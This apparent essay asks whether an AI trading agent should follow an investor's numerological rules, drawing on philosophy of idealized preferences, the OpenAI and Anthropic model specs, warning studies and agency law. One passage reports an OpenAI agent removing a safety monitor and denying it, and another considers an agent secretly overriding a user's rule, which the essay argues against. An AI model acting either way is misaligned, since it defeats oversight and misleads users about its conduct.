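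A developer might try to split an investor's belief in auspicious hours into two claims. The first is that trades made at those hours earn more, which can be checked against price records. The second is that a certain hour is the right one for beginning an enterprise, which no price record could refute. The agent could correct the first claim and leave the second alone. This works well for an investor who would keep the rule even if it never made money, but less well for one who believes that observance brings a real reward, which may come as a child's recovery instead of a higher share price. Someone might call that belief false, but market data couldn't show that it is.

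Yudkowsky was bolder about a similar case, in which Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He expected Fred to realize eventually that celestial beings are a myth, but to wish even more strongly to be free of hatred. An idealizer could similarly drop the inauspicious hours and keep the investor's wish to live devoutly. But the investor might reply that observing the hours is a large part of living devoutly. Persuading them otherwise would take years, if it worked at all. That puts the idealized preference at least a medium distance from the investor's current one, and Yudkowsky told human helpers to stay well short of that.

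Developers also need to be consistent. Few would let an agent trade on a Saturday for an observant Jew on the grounds that he might not be observant if he were fully informed. If the same developers let it trade during Rahu Kaal for someone who avoids trading then, the most likely explanation is that they are more used to the Sabbath than to Rahu Kaal.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

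David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Some facts about a life can be learned only by living it. To judge which of several lives would be best for someone, the informed self would have to know what living each one is like, and it is hard to see how one person could.

*Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the two main ways the informed self could try to learn what different lives are like. It could live them one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would then affect how it experienced the later ones. Sobel's example, which he repeats in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is a first kiss. Someone who has been kissed many times can't experience another kiss as a person who has never been kissed would. Alternatively, the informed self could forget each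 life before starting the next. It would then judge each life without knowing the others, and if the judgements conflicted, something else would have to decide between them.

Connie Rosati (1995) raised a related doubt about the informed self's authority. If that self really had lived as a monk, a gambler and a fund manager, those experiences would have changed its character, and the investor could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should count as their own good. A self that has lived contentedly both with and without the almanac may be better informed than the devout investor about everything else, but it no longer knows what it is like to take the almanac for granted.

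Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. If the informed self is allowed to be slightly wrong, it doesn't need to have lived every life. Other theorists require less information. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false belief, and David Lewis only an accurate imagination.

The smaller requirement is enough for the price rule. The agent has to imagine the investor with one belief about digits corrected and everything else unchanged. This imagined investor differs from the actual one about as little as Fred after looking in the boxes differs from Fred before. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much stronger when the correction changes beliefs that are central to how someone lives. An agent should probably trust its picture of an informed investor less when it has to change more about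 the investor to form that picture.

### Why correct preferences at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles these theorists to move from actual wants to informed ones. Harsanyi and others hold that things are good for people because people want them. On that view, Enoch argued, better information cannot make wants more accurate, because there is nothing for them to be accurate about. In his analogy, replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show, but if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. He exempted from this objection only theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

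Sobel replied that information helps people to want the thing itself rather than something they have imagined. For example, a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. The marriage she imagines isn't possible. Similarly, someone comparing ice creams might clean their palate between flavours to find out how each one tastes, without assuming that there is a correct favourite. An investor who wants to buy at $20.38 because they imagine getting a lucky share wants something that nobody can sell them. They will get an ordinary share at a slightly lower price. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

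The agent may not need to wait for Sobel and Enoch to agree. When the investor wants an 8 only for the sake of profit, the agent can check whether the 8 makes money, which doesn't depend on what the investor believes. Sobel considers a similar defence, which uses information only to find better means to what people already want, and notes that Enoch rejects it too. Enoch would ask why some actual wants should count and others should not. A theory of well-being needs an answer to that, but an agent can often get one from the investor, who has said that the account is for making money. Enoch's challenge remains when new information would change what the investor wants for its own sake. An agent that favours the changed want over the present one then needs a better reason than that it came later.

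### A rational agent inside the person

Economists have their own version of idealized preferences. When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the practice, called it preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it rests on a strange picture of the human being, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell, and that behavioural economists explain the shell in detail but never explain how the agent inside comes to have its preferences.

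In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The situation was otherwise the same, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. Anyone trying to correct the students' preferences would have to say what a mug is really worth to them, and there may be no answer.

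Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man named Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner would be immune to this. It is not clear why he should be, because being tempted by a cake in front of you is not a failure of logic or knowledge. The dread of 4 may be similar. A brilliant and perfectly informed version of the investor would know that the number is harmless but might still dread it.

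They do accept purification in some cases. Energy companies often sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers confused by the tariffs sometimes pick a more expensive one. We can fairly call that a mistake, because everyone can rank offers of the same product by price. The price rule is very close to this case if the investor cares only about money. If two sellers offered the same share, one at $20.41 and the other at $20.48, and the investor paid $20.48 to get the 8, the error would be clear without looking into the investor's mind. But if the investor likes the 8 itself, the two purchases are no longer the same product, and the case is more like the mug.

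Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being. He doesn't think that satisfying them, even when they are informed, is what makes people's lives go well. The evidence is usually good because people tend to choose with their own well-being in mind. Choices based on false beliefs are poor evidence, which gives him a simple reason to discount them. His view would also satisfy Enoch, because it allows preferences to be wrong about well-being, as a watch can be wrong about the time. The drawback is that what people want no longer settles what is good for them.

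Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification differently, by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how people reason, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only the structural kind, so we needn't suppose that the investor has a second reasoner inside them. Someone who wants only profit, knows that an 8 earns nothing and still insists on one has conflicting attitudes, and purification only has to remove the conflict. This answers the objection that purification relies on a strange psychology, but it doesn't tell the agent which attitude to remove. The investor could become consistent by giving up the 8, or by admitting that they never wanted only profit.

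### Discarding only choices made in error

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a more cautious method that starts from choices instead of hidden preferences. It treats option *x* as better for the person than option *y*, written *xP\*y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*, the method doesn't rank them. According to Bernheim and Rangel, any criterion that ranks more options must overrule some of the person's choices.

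Suppose that on ten mornings the investor could either wait for a price ending in 8 or buy immediately. They waited on eight mornings and bought immediately on two, so the method doesn't rank either option above the other. Bernheim and Rangel suggested deleting choices that are suspect because the circumstances made it harder for the person to take in information or act on their own plans. Perhaps the app was flashing a countdown clock on the two mornings when the investor bought immediately. Without those two choices, the investor always waited, so waiting counts as better for them, which supports following the price rule. But if the investor had waited on the other eight mornings because a confusing screen suggested that unfilled orders would go through at the close, those eight choices would be deleted instead, and buying immediately would count as better.

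Infante and colleagues consider this similar to purification, because the economist still has to decide which circumstances are suspect. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* emphasizes that the method differs because it defines welfare by choice itself and needs no unverifiable assumptions about what people really want. That is a considerable advantage for an AI agent, because the investor can check the record of a confusing screen or a flashing clock but has no such record for the agent's theory of what the investor would want with better beliefs.

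The method helps much less with the belief that 8 is lucky, because the investor held that belief on all ten mornings. If the agent counts the belief as an impairment, it has to delete every choice and has no evidence left. If it doesn't, the rule still applies. Either way, the agent can't conclude that the investor would be better off buying at $20.41. To conclude that, it would need at least one choice the investor made knowing that the digit has no effect on what the share earns. The simplest way to get one is to tell the investor this and let them choose again.

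## The case for warning first and then obeying

Under the third position, the agent tells the investor the facts and what it expects the rule to cost, then lets them choose again. If the investor still wants the rule, the agent follows it. People who hold this position accept that preferences often rest on mistakes, but they think the person who made the mistake should correct it.

### Mill's bridge

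Mill argued that a bystander may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, but only if there is no time to warn him and no doubt that the bridge is unsafe. Mill thought this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river." If the bridge were merely risky, only the man could judge whether his reason for crossing was worth the danger, so others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

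He treated poisons similarly. He opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, but he thought the law could require a warning label, since any buyer would want to know that a drug is poisonous.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned the bridge example into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalism overrules a person's choice even when it is informed and voluntary. Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice that would harm the person only if the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Coercion, great agitation or a false belief about what one is doing can make a choice nonvoluntary. Feinberg thought a choice could be voluntary enough without perfect knowledge or calm, but he required it to be more voluntary when the likely harm was serious or hard to reverse.

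Feinberg was writing about what the criminal law may forbid. Applied to a trading agent, his principle would let the agent hold an order briefly while it checks whether the investor understands what the order will do. Once the investor shows that they do, the agent has no further reason to hold it.

The agent rarely needs to delay an order that follows the price rule. The investor can cancel the $20.38 order any time before it fills, so the agent can place it and send the warning at the same time.

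The code rule could cost more, because the investor may not have realized how many companies it excludes. But the agent can invest in companies the rule allows while it waits for an answer, and the investor can add the others later.

The hour rule is the closest match to Mill's bridge. Suppose the investor lives in Chicago and has been copying Rahu Kaal times for Delhi from a website. They want to avoid the inauspicious period but are avoiding the wrong one, so the agent should tell them, even if its developers think that no hour is luckier than another. If the investor has the right times and observes them out of religious conviction, the choice is fully voluntary. The agent can mention that the price may rise before noon, but it has no grounds for delaying an order to argue about astrology.

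The investor who compulsively checks every price for a 4 is a harder case, because they may already know everything a warning would tell them. Feinberg would ask whether the compulsion leaves the choice voluntary enough. A trading agent is badly placed to judge that, and would be rash to treat every strong feeling about a number as a compulsion.

### Why not just correct the order

Suppose an agent secretly ignores the price rule for a year and leaves the investor $60 better off than the rule would have. People who favor warning first and then obeying still object, and not only because the agent deceived the investor.

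The secret correction also misleads the investor about whether the rule works. They believe every order ended in 8, and the account did well, so the 8s appear to work. Next year they might put in $50,000, or recommend the rule to a friend whose agent really follows it. With a warning and an accurate record, they could have checked which orders filled and judged the rule for themselves.

The agent doesn't learn anything either. It has assumed that the investor would rather have $60 than a year of 8s, and an investor who doesn't know about the correction can't object to it. If the account was a gift for the grandmother, the investor would probably have said so in the first reply to a warning.

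A broker with millions of customers is unlikely to keep it secret for long that its agent ignores their rules. Once people know, every customer has to wonder whether their statements are accurate, including those who never had an unusual rule. Someone who judges by results could plausibly say that one investor in one year, who never finds out, has $60 and no complaint, but they would also have to count this wider loss of trust. Customers who wanted the $60 could get it honestly by agreeing in advance that the agent may drop a rule when it costs more than a few dollars.

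### A warning for the price rule

For an order of 100 shares, a good warning might read:

> I'll bid $20.38 so that the price ends in 8. The shares are on offer at $20.41, so you won't get them unless the price falls. If it does fall, you save $3. If it rises by 20 cents and you buy then, you pay $20 more than you would now. The last digit has no effect on how the company performs. I'll keep the order open until the close unless you tell me otherwise.

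The agent says in the first sentence that it will obey, so an investor who has made up their mind can stop reading. It gives the costs of this order in dollars. It mentions the possible saving as well as the possible loss, because the loss alone would be an argument for buying now. It also corrects the one belief that would matter to an investor who only wants profit. It doesn't give the odds that the price will fall, which it probably doesn't know, and it doesn't call the rule a superstition or ask the investor to justify it.

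The warning is about 75 words long, which is short enough to read once but too long to read every day. An investor who placed 200 orders in a year and spent 30 seconds on each warning would spend an hour and forty minutes reading about sums that are mostly around $3. The agent should send the warning once, when the investor sets the rule or places the first order under it. After that, it could report in one line of a monthly summary how many orders filled, how many didn't, and what the missed ones cost. A second warning makes sense if those costs pass a limit the investor has chosen, or if the rule is about to have an effect the first warning didn't cover, such as delaying a sale while the price drops. When another interruption is worth the investor's time depends on how much is at stake and how unsure the agent is.

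A warning about the code rule should name companies, because "about 27 percent of listings" is hard to picture. For example, the carmaker BYD trades in Shenzhen as 002594, which the rule forbids, but also in Hong Kong as 1211, which it allows. An agent that points this out helps the investor keep the rule at a lower cost, which is more useful than telling them the rule is expensive.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

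Robinhood's customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies' policies on unwise instructions affect anyone who gives a Robinhood agent a price rule. Both companies want their models to do something close to warning the user and then obeying.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document last revised on 29 October 2026, sets out how the company's models should behave. The new version has five core values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One is human agency, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

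Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the investor. In it, OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs, "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to raise those points when appropriate, as with an angry email the user may regret sending. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

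That last rule prevents an agent from buying at $20.41 just because a better-informed investor would probably agree to it. The agent may predict what that investor would want, but it can use the prediction only to decide what to tell the actual investor. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots, and then let them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. The email example is fairly easy because waiting an hour usually does no harm, whereas an investor who waits that long can miss the chance to buy the share.

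OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The investor has specified the last digit of the price, so this guidance doesn't permit the agent to change it. It does apply to questions the investor left open, such as whether to keep bidding the next day if the order doesn't fill.

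The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A broker that builds an agent on OpenAI's models would be a developer, so if it forbade calendar rules, the agent would normally have to refuse the investor's request for one. The broker could probably also tell the agent not to comment on customers' strategies, and the agent would then obey the investor without giving a warning first.

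Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The document applies to the company's general-access models and does not fully fit some specialized ones, which would matter if a broker used one of those. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also warns Claude against moralizing when nobody has asked, and against handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise.

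An agent that followed either document would probably treat the $20.38 order in much the same way, but the documents differ more in their approach. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. OpenAI relies heavily on whose instruction ranks higher, while Anthropic leaves more for Claude to weigh, including the user's long-term welfare. Claude might therefore be a little more willing to object a second time if an investor wanted to put the whole $10,000 into one company at an auspicious minute, though this is a guess from the texts.

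Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before the update, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Such an agent could also misreport a share price.

### Do warnings change what people do with money?

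Warnings sometimes change what people do, especially when they are concrete and arrive just before a decision. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested this at a national chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans until the borrower's next payday. Their 2011 paper, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, reports that showing borrowers how the fees add up over several pay periods reduced borrowing by about 11 percent over the next four months. That is a worthwhile effect for a cheap intervention, but most of the borrowing continued.

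Investors can be harder to persuade. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (2010), James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the same index of American shares, so there was little reason to pay more than the lowest fee. Participants failed to minimize fees even when they didn't have to look them up. Many focused more on the funds' past returns, which differed mainly because the funds had started at different times.

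For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues worked with a large German brokerage that offered unbiased investment advice to about 8,000 customers. Only about 5 percent accepted, and they hardly followed it. The investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to take it. An agent's warning would at least reach people who would never sign up for advice, because they would see it when they placed an order.

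The evidence on financial education is more divided. In 2014 Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer combined 201 studies and found that financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the differences in people's financial behaviour. Its effects also faded with time, so they suggested teaching people just before they make a particular decision. In 2022 Tim Kaiser and colleagues analysed 76 randomized experiments and found that, on average, education improved both knowledge and behaviour, with no sign that the effects faded quickly. Either result gives reasonable support for sending the investor a short message when they set a rule.

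None of these experiments involved lucky numbers, and they mostly measured whether people changed their behaviour. A supporter of warning first would reject that test, because the warning has worked if an investor reads that waiting may cost $20, understands it and still wants the 8. A warning fails if the investor doesn't read it, doesn't understand it, or gives up the rule only to stop the messages.

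### Warnings that people ignore

People who see a warning too often stop reading it. In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the safety alerts that hospital software showed them when they prescribed drugs. Ignoring the alerts was often sensible because many were irrelevant to the patient, but the habit makes it easier to miss the alert that matters.

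People heed some kinds of warnings much more than others, however. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users continued past about 10 percent of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which gives people a reason to distrust them. A trading agent that warned about every three-cent difference would give its customers a similar reason to distrust its warnings.

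A developer might make warnings harder to ignore, for example by having the investor retype the rule before each order. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Gero, 2026) reports a test of six such obstacles with 24 people using chatbots to write. All six made the task longer and more laborious, but they also made participants feel that the result was more their own. The same obstacle could help or hinder, depending on what the person was trying to do. Retyping the price rule might help an investor who set it on a whim, but it would only annoy one who has kept it for ten years.

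### Warnings as pressure

The opposite problem arises when people take the agent too seriously. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat AI models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions. In public records of 68,000 prompts, this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who often hadn't realized they were using AI in this way and were unhappy to find out.

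Cheng and colleagues compare these models to the oracle at Delphi and to the astrologers who advised medieval rulers. An investor who gives up the almanac because the agent sounded confident may only be trusting the agent the way they trusted the almanac. They have no more reasons than before, and they will probably also believe the next agent if it recommends the cheapest hour on a price chart.

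A warning can also put pressure on people who don't believe it. A devout investor who has to explain their religion before each trade may give up the hour rule to be left alone. A broker that earns more when customers trade more often may welcome this, and could make its warnings a little more discouraging each month without refusing an order. Customers would find it hard to prove this from their own messages, but the pattern would be visible in the broker's records if customers with harmless rules kept dropping them after the third or fourth warning. Keeping the rule should take no more effort than dropping it, and the rule should stay in place if the customer doesn't reply to a warning.

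### When nobody is awake

When an agent trades overnight, the investor may be asleep and impossible to warn. With the price rule, the agent can place the order and give the warning in the morning, since the worst likely result is a missed purchase. With the hour rule, the warning can't wait until morning, and if the agent holds the order until the investor wakes up, the hour will have passed. To warn first and then obey that rule, the agent has to warn the investor before they go to bed.

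Mill's exception for emergencies allows a bystander to stop someone from crossing a bridge known to be unsafe when there is no time to warn them. It gives an agent little reason to sell a share that starts to fall at three in the morning, during hours that the investor has ruled out, because nobody knows that the share will keep falling. The agent should have asked in advance what to do in such a case. If it didn't, it should keep to the rule and send a message that the investor will see on waking.

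Some instructions are too unusual for anyone to have planned for. Suppose an investor who normally spends $200 at a time leaves an instruction at midnight to put $8,888 into one company at 2:08. From most customers this would look like a typing error, but this investor may have chosen the amount and the time carefully. If the agent buys, the investor may wake up with almost nine tenths of the account in one stock. If it waits past 2:08, it can no longer follow the instruction.

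Feinberg's principle probably favours waiting, because the possible loss is large and the agent has real doubt about whether the investor meant the instruction. But waiting would make a sincere investor miss their auspicious minute, so the agent should ask as soon as the instruction arrives, while the investor may still be awake.

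## The case for letting the agent's role decide

A human broker who received that midnight instruction to put $8,888 into one company would first consider what the client had hired them to do. A broker who only places orders would confirm the amount and buy. A manager who looks after the client's savings would also have to think about the risk of holding so much in one stock. People who hold the fourth position want AI agents to differ in the same way, so they think whether an agent should follow the investor's three rules depends on its role.

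### Standards that come with a job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a philosophical case that an AI system serving a person in a particular role should meet the standards that suit that role, not just satisfy the person's preferences. Preferences change over time and between settings, and people form them from their values and from what others expect of them. The paper therefore treats preferences as useful evidence of what matters to someone, but as a poor target for the system to aim at.

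Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, although they usually describe it as training on human preferences. Companies pay people to compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. Those people judge whether an answer is truthful or follows the instructions, rather than whether they would like it for themselves.

The role of a general-purpose assistant is to be a good assistant, and the paper suggests what that involves. A good assistant doesn't assume that preferences carry over from one part of life to another, so it would not conclude that an investor who accepts 4s in grocery bills also accepts them in the investment account. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also considers the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request. An investor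 who values family custom has a reason to keep the price rule, while one who mainly wants to pay for a daughter's education may have a reason to drop it.

The paper doesn't offer a definitive list and says society will have to decide on one collectively. The role of "good assistant" is probably too broad to determine what an agent should do with the $20.38 order, but narrower roles have more definite standards.

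People expect different things of a tutor, an employee and a neighbour. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) examines how far those expectations should extend to AI systems in similar roles. Some differences between people and software matter here. For example, a human broker could fairly refuse to get up at two in the morning to act at a client's auspicious hour, but an agent doesn't get tired, so it lacks that reason to refuse.

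### What agents owe under the law

Courts have spent centuries working out what people owe to those they act for. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarized the results in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't binding, but courts often rely on it. Three of the duties it lists bear on the investor's rules:

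- An agent must act only within their authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.
- An agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. Any special skills the agent has count among the circumstances.
- An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know, or that are material to the agent's duties.

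A human agent who thinks a lawful instruction like the price rule is unwise can say so or resign, but has no authority to buy at $20.41. The third duty gives the agent a reason to mention that the order may never fill. General agency law therefore comes fairly close to a rule of warning first and then obeying. The role matters most for the second duty, because careful work means something different for a messenger than for a fund manager.

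Principals can't spell everything out, so agents also have implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100. If one service charges $75 and another $95, the agent can reasonably choose the $95 service when the cheaper one has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows where the investor lives could use that city's sunrise for the hour rule if the investor hasn't named a city, but it could not change or ignore the rule itself.

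Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty, another of the agent's duties. In one of their examples, an AI agent finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A trading agent would be similarly disloyal if it dropped the hour rule because its broker earns more when customers trade more. It would be acting for the broker, even if the investor ended up better off.

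### A broker, an adviser and a manager

Financial regulators divide the work more finely, according to who makes the decision.

A broker has the fewest duties when executing an unsolicited order, meaning a trade the customer thought of. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, applies only when a broker recommends something to an ordinary customer. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main investment law, a firm that executes a client's own order for ordinary listed shares need not check whether the investment is appropriate, as long as it tells the client that it won't. British rules are much the same.

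Brokers must still seek the best result for the client, but MiFID II requires a firm to follow any specific instruction the client gives. It must also warn clients beforehand that such instructions may prevent it from getting them the best result. These rules fit the price rule closely, so an agent acting as a broker would give one general warning and bid $20.38.

The hour rule is just as simple for a broker. In the US, a broker needs written authority to choose a customer's investments, but the customer can orally let the broker pick the time and price of a particular trade, normally for that day only. An investor who sets the hour rule keeps the choice of time. The code rule hardly comes up, because the investor picks the companies. But if the investor forbids codes with a 4 and later orders shares in Wharf, which trades as 0004, the two instructions conflict, and the agent should ask which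 one the investor means.

A firm that recommends investments has to know much more about its customer. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given their age, finances, goals, risk tolerance and anything else they disclose in connection with the recommendation. An investor who mentions the code rule has disclosed it, so the broker can apparently take it into account without deciding whether it is sensible. There is a precedent in Europe, where advisers have had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences since 2022. If a client wants to avoid coal companies even if coal is profitable, the adviser has to consider that when judging whether an investment is suitable.

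An agent in the adviser's role would suggest only shares that the code rule allows, but it would also have to consider the whole portfolio. If the rule excluded most of a market's banks, the agent should say so before the investor accepts a portfolio without them. The hour rule affects how long the advice stays good. A recommendation to buy at $20.41, given at 10:45, may be a bad one by noon, so the agent should say how high the price can go before the investor should reconsider.

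Some clients hear a firm's advice and want something else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority calls them "insistent clients" and has guidance for firms that agree to help them. The firm should tell the client that they are going against its recommendation, explain the risks, and get the client to acknowledge this, in their own words if possible. An agent could do the same for an investor who wants to put $8,888 into one company.

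A manager with discretion chooses investments without asking the client each time. Most such managers in the US are investment advisers, who owe their clients a fiduciary duty. They must serve the client's best interest and not put their own first. Even so, clients can limit what a manager does. One SEC rule lets firms run many clients' accounts in much the same way without registering as a fund if, among other conditions, each client can impose reasonable restrictions, such as naming shares the manager may not buy. The code rule would simply produce a long list of such shares, and the manager would look for the best replacements among the remaining companies.

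The hour rule is harder for a manager because it also applies to selling. If a share collapses at eleven on a Friday morning, the duty of care favors selling at once, but the duty to follow instructions favors waiting until noon. As with overnight trading, the manager should have asked about this in advance. A human manager who trades for a thousand clients at once might also refuse the rule as unworkable because each client could need a separate timetable, but that would be a weak excuse for an AI agent.

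An agent in any of these roles may not quietly drop a client's lawful rule because it thinks the client would be better off. An adviser has to find out and explain more than a broker does, and a manager may make more of the decisions, but all three must follow the client's express limits. So the law offers little support for following a client's idealized preference over an instruction, even when the client has handed over most of the decisions.

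### Which role does a trading agent have?

Robinhood treats its agents as tools for customers who make their own decisions. Roberts reports the company's view that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that taking an agent's suggestion is like taking one from the internet or a friend. The *Agentic Trading overview* describes the agent's account as self-directed. Robinhood offers portfolio management separately, through a registered adviser. The *RAM Advisory Agreement* requires clients of that service to answer questions about their age, finances, experience, goals and tolerance for risk.

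The comparison with a friend fits some requests better than others. An investor who asks for 100 shares at $20.38 is directing the trade. But in one example prompt from Robinhood's overview, the customer asks the agent to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. That customer has chosen the industry but left the agent to choose the companies. The agent can also read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, which few people would show a friend.

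Friends don't usually charge for suggestions either, but Robinhood plans to charge customers to use most of the models. Payment matters because US law defines an investment adviser as someone who gives advice as a business and for compensation. Brokers are exempt if the advice is solely incidental to their brokerage work and they receive no special compensation for it. It is unclear whether a fee for running a model would count as payment for advice.

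Robinhood has tried to define its agent's role by contract. Its *AI Agent Agreement* is a pre-release version for employees who tested the in-app agent, so the public terms may differ. Testers had to accept that the agent is not an investment adviser, that it carries out strategies they configure, and that they alone judge whether an investment suits them. They also had to accept that they might not see quotes or disclosures when the agent trades on its own. An executing broker can reasonably leave suitability to customers who have looked at the trade, but customers whose agent trades on its own may not have done so.

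Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell wrote in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) that the question is open. If an autonomous system that recommends or places trades does give investment advice, someone has to be the adviser. That could be the developer of the agent, the platform that deploys it, or the firm that licenses it to customers. They expect that the SEC may answer case by case through enforcement, and that the litigation could last for years. Members of Congress have asked too. On 23 June seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman about how the agency plans to police agentic trading, according to Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

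FINRA has been more concerned with agents that exceed their role than with what the role is. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns about agents that go beyond the authority a user actually gave or intended to give. An agent that buys at $20.41 despite the price rule exceeds both. An agent that is free to choose companies and puts the whole account into one may stay within its actual authority but go well beyond what the investor intended. FINRA adds that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

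FINRA's next report, published a year later in December 2026, suggests stricter precautions to brokerage firms. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, it recommends practices such as giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping them out of trading and payment systems, and keeping detailed logs of what they do. These practices fit agents that do a firm's internal work better than agents that customers use to trade. If a firm applied them to the investor's agent, the agent could not place an order under any of the three rules.

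Agency law doesn't settle the question either, because its duties bind people. The Restatement says in a comment that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, and it treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If the trading agent is the investor's instrument, the investor has in effect placed every order personally, which is close to Robinhood's view. That view is easier to accept when the customer brings the agent than when Robinhood supplies the agent along with its tools and interface.

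Legal scholars disagree about how much agency law can help. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses it to identify problems such as divided loyalty and agents who know more than their principals. But he doubts that the usual remedies, including incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work on systems that are so fast and hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to satisfy it through engineering.

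Part of Desai and Riedl's answer is the API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another. A human broker keeps to the code rule partly because the client could sue. With an AI agent, the broker's API could reject any order for a listing code with a 4 in it, whatever the agent had concluded about the investor's real wishes. It could enforce the hour rule with a list of permitted times. This is more reliable than a threat of damages, at least for rules that a computer can check. But an API can't make an agent loyal, or make it mention that the investor has the wrong city's calendar. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents in loyalty as part of alignment.

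### One assistant with three jobs

Suppose the investor asks an agent which Hong Kong carmakers look promising. The agent describes four and recommends one. The investor tells it to buy 100 shares, then adds, "Do the same every month with whatever looks best." Within a minute or two, the agent has given advice, executed an order and taken on discretion over future purchases. If its duties depend on its role, they have changed twice, and the investor probably hasn't noticed.

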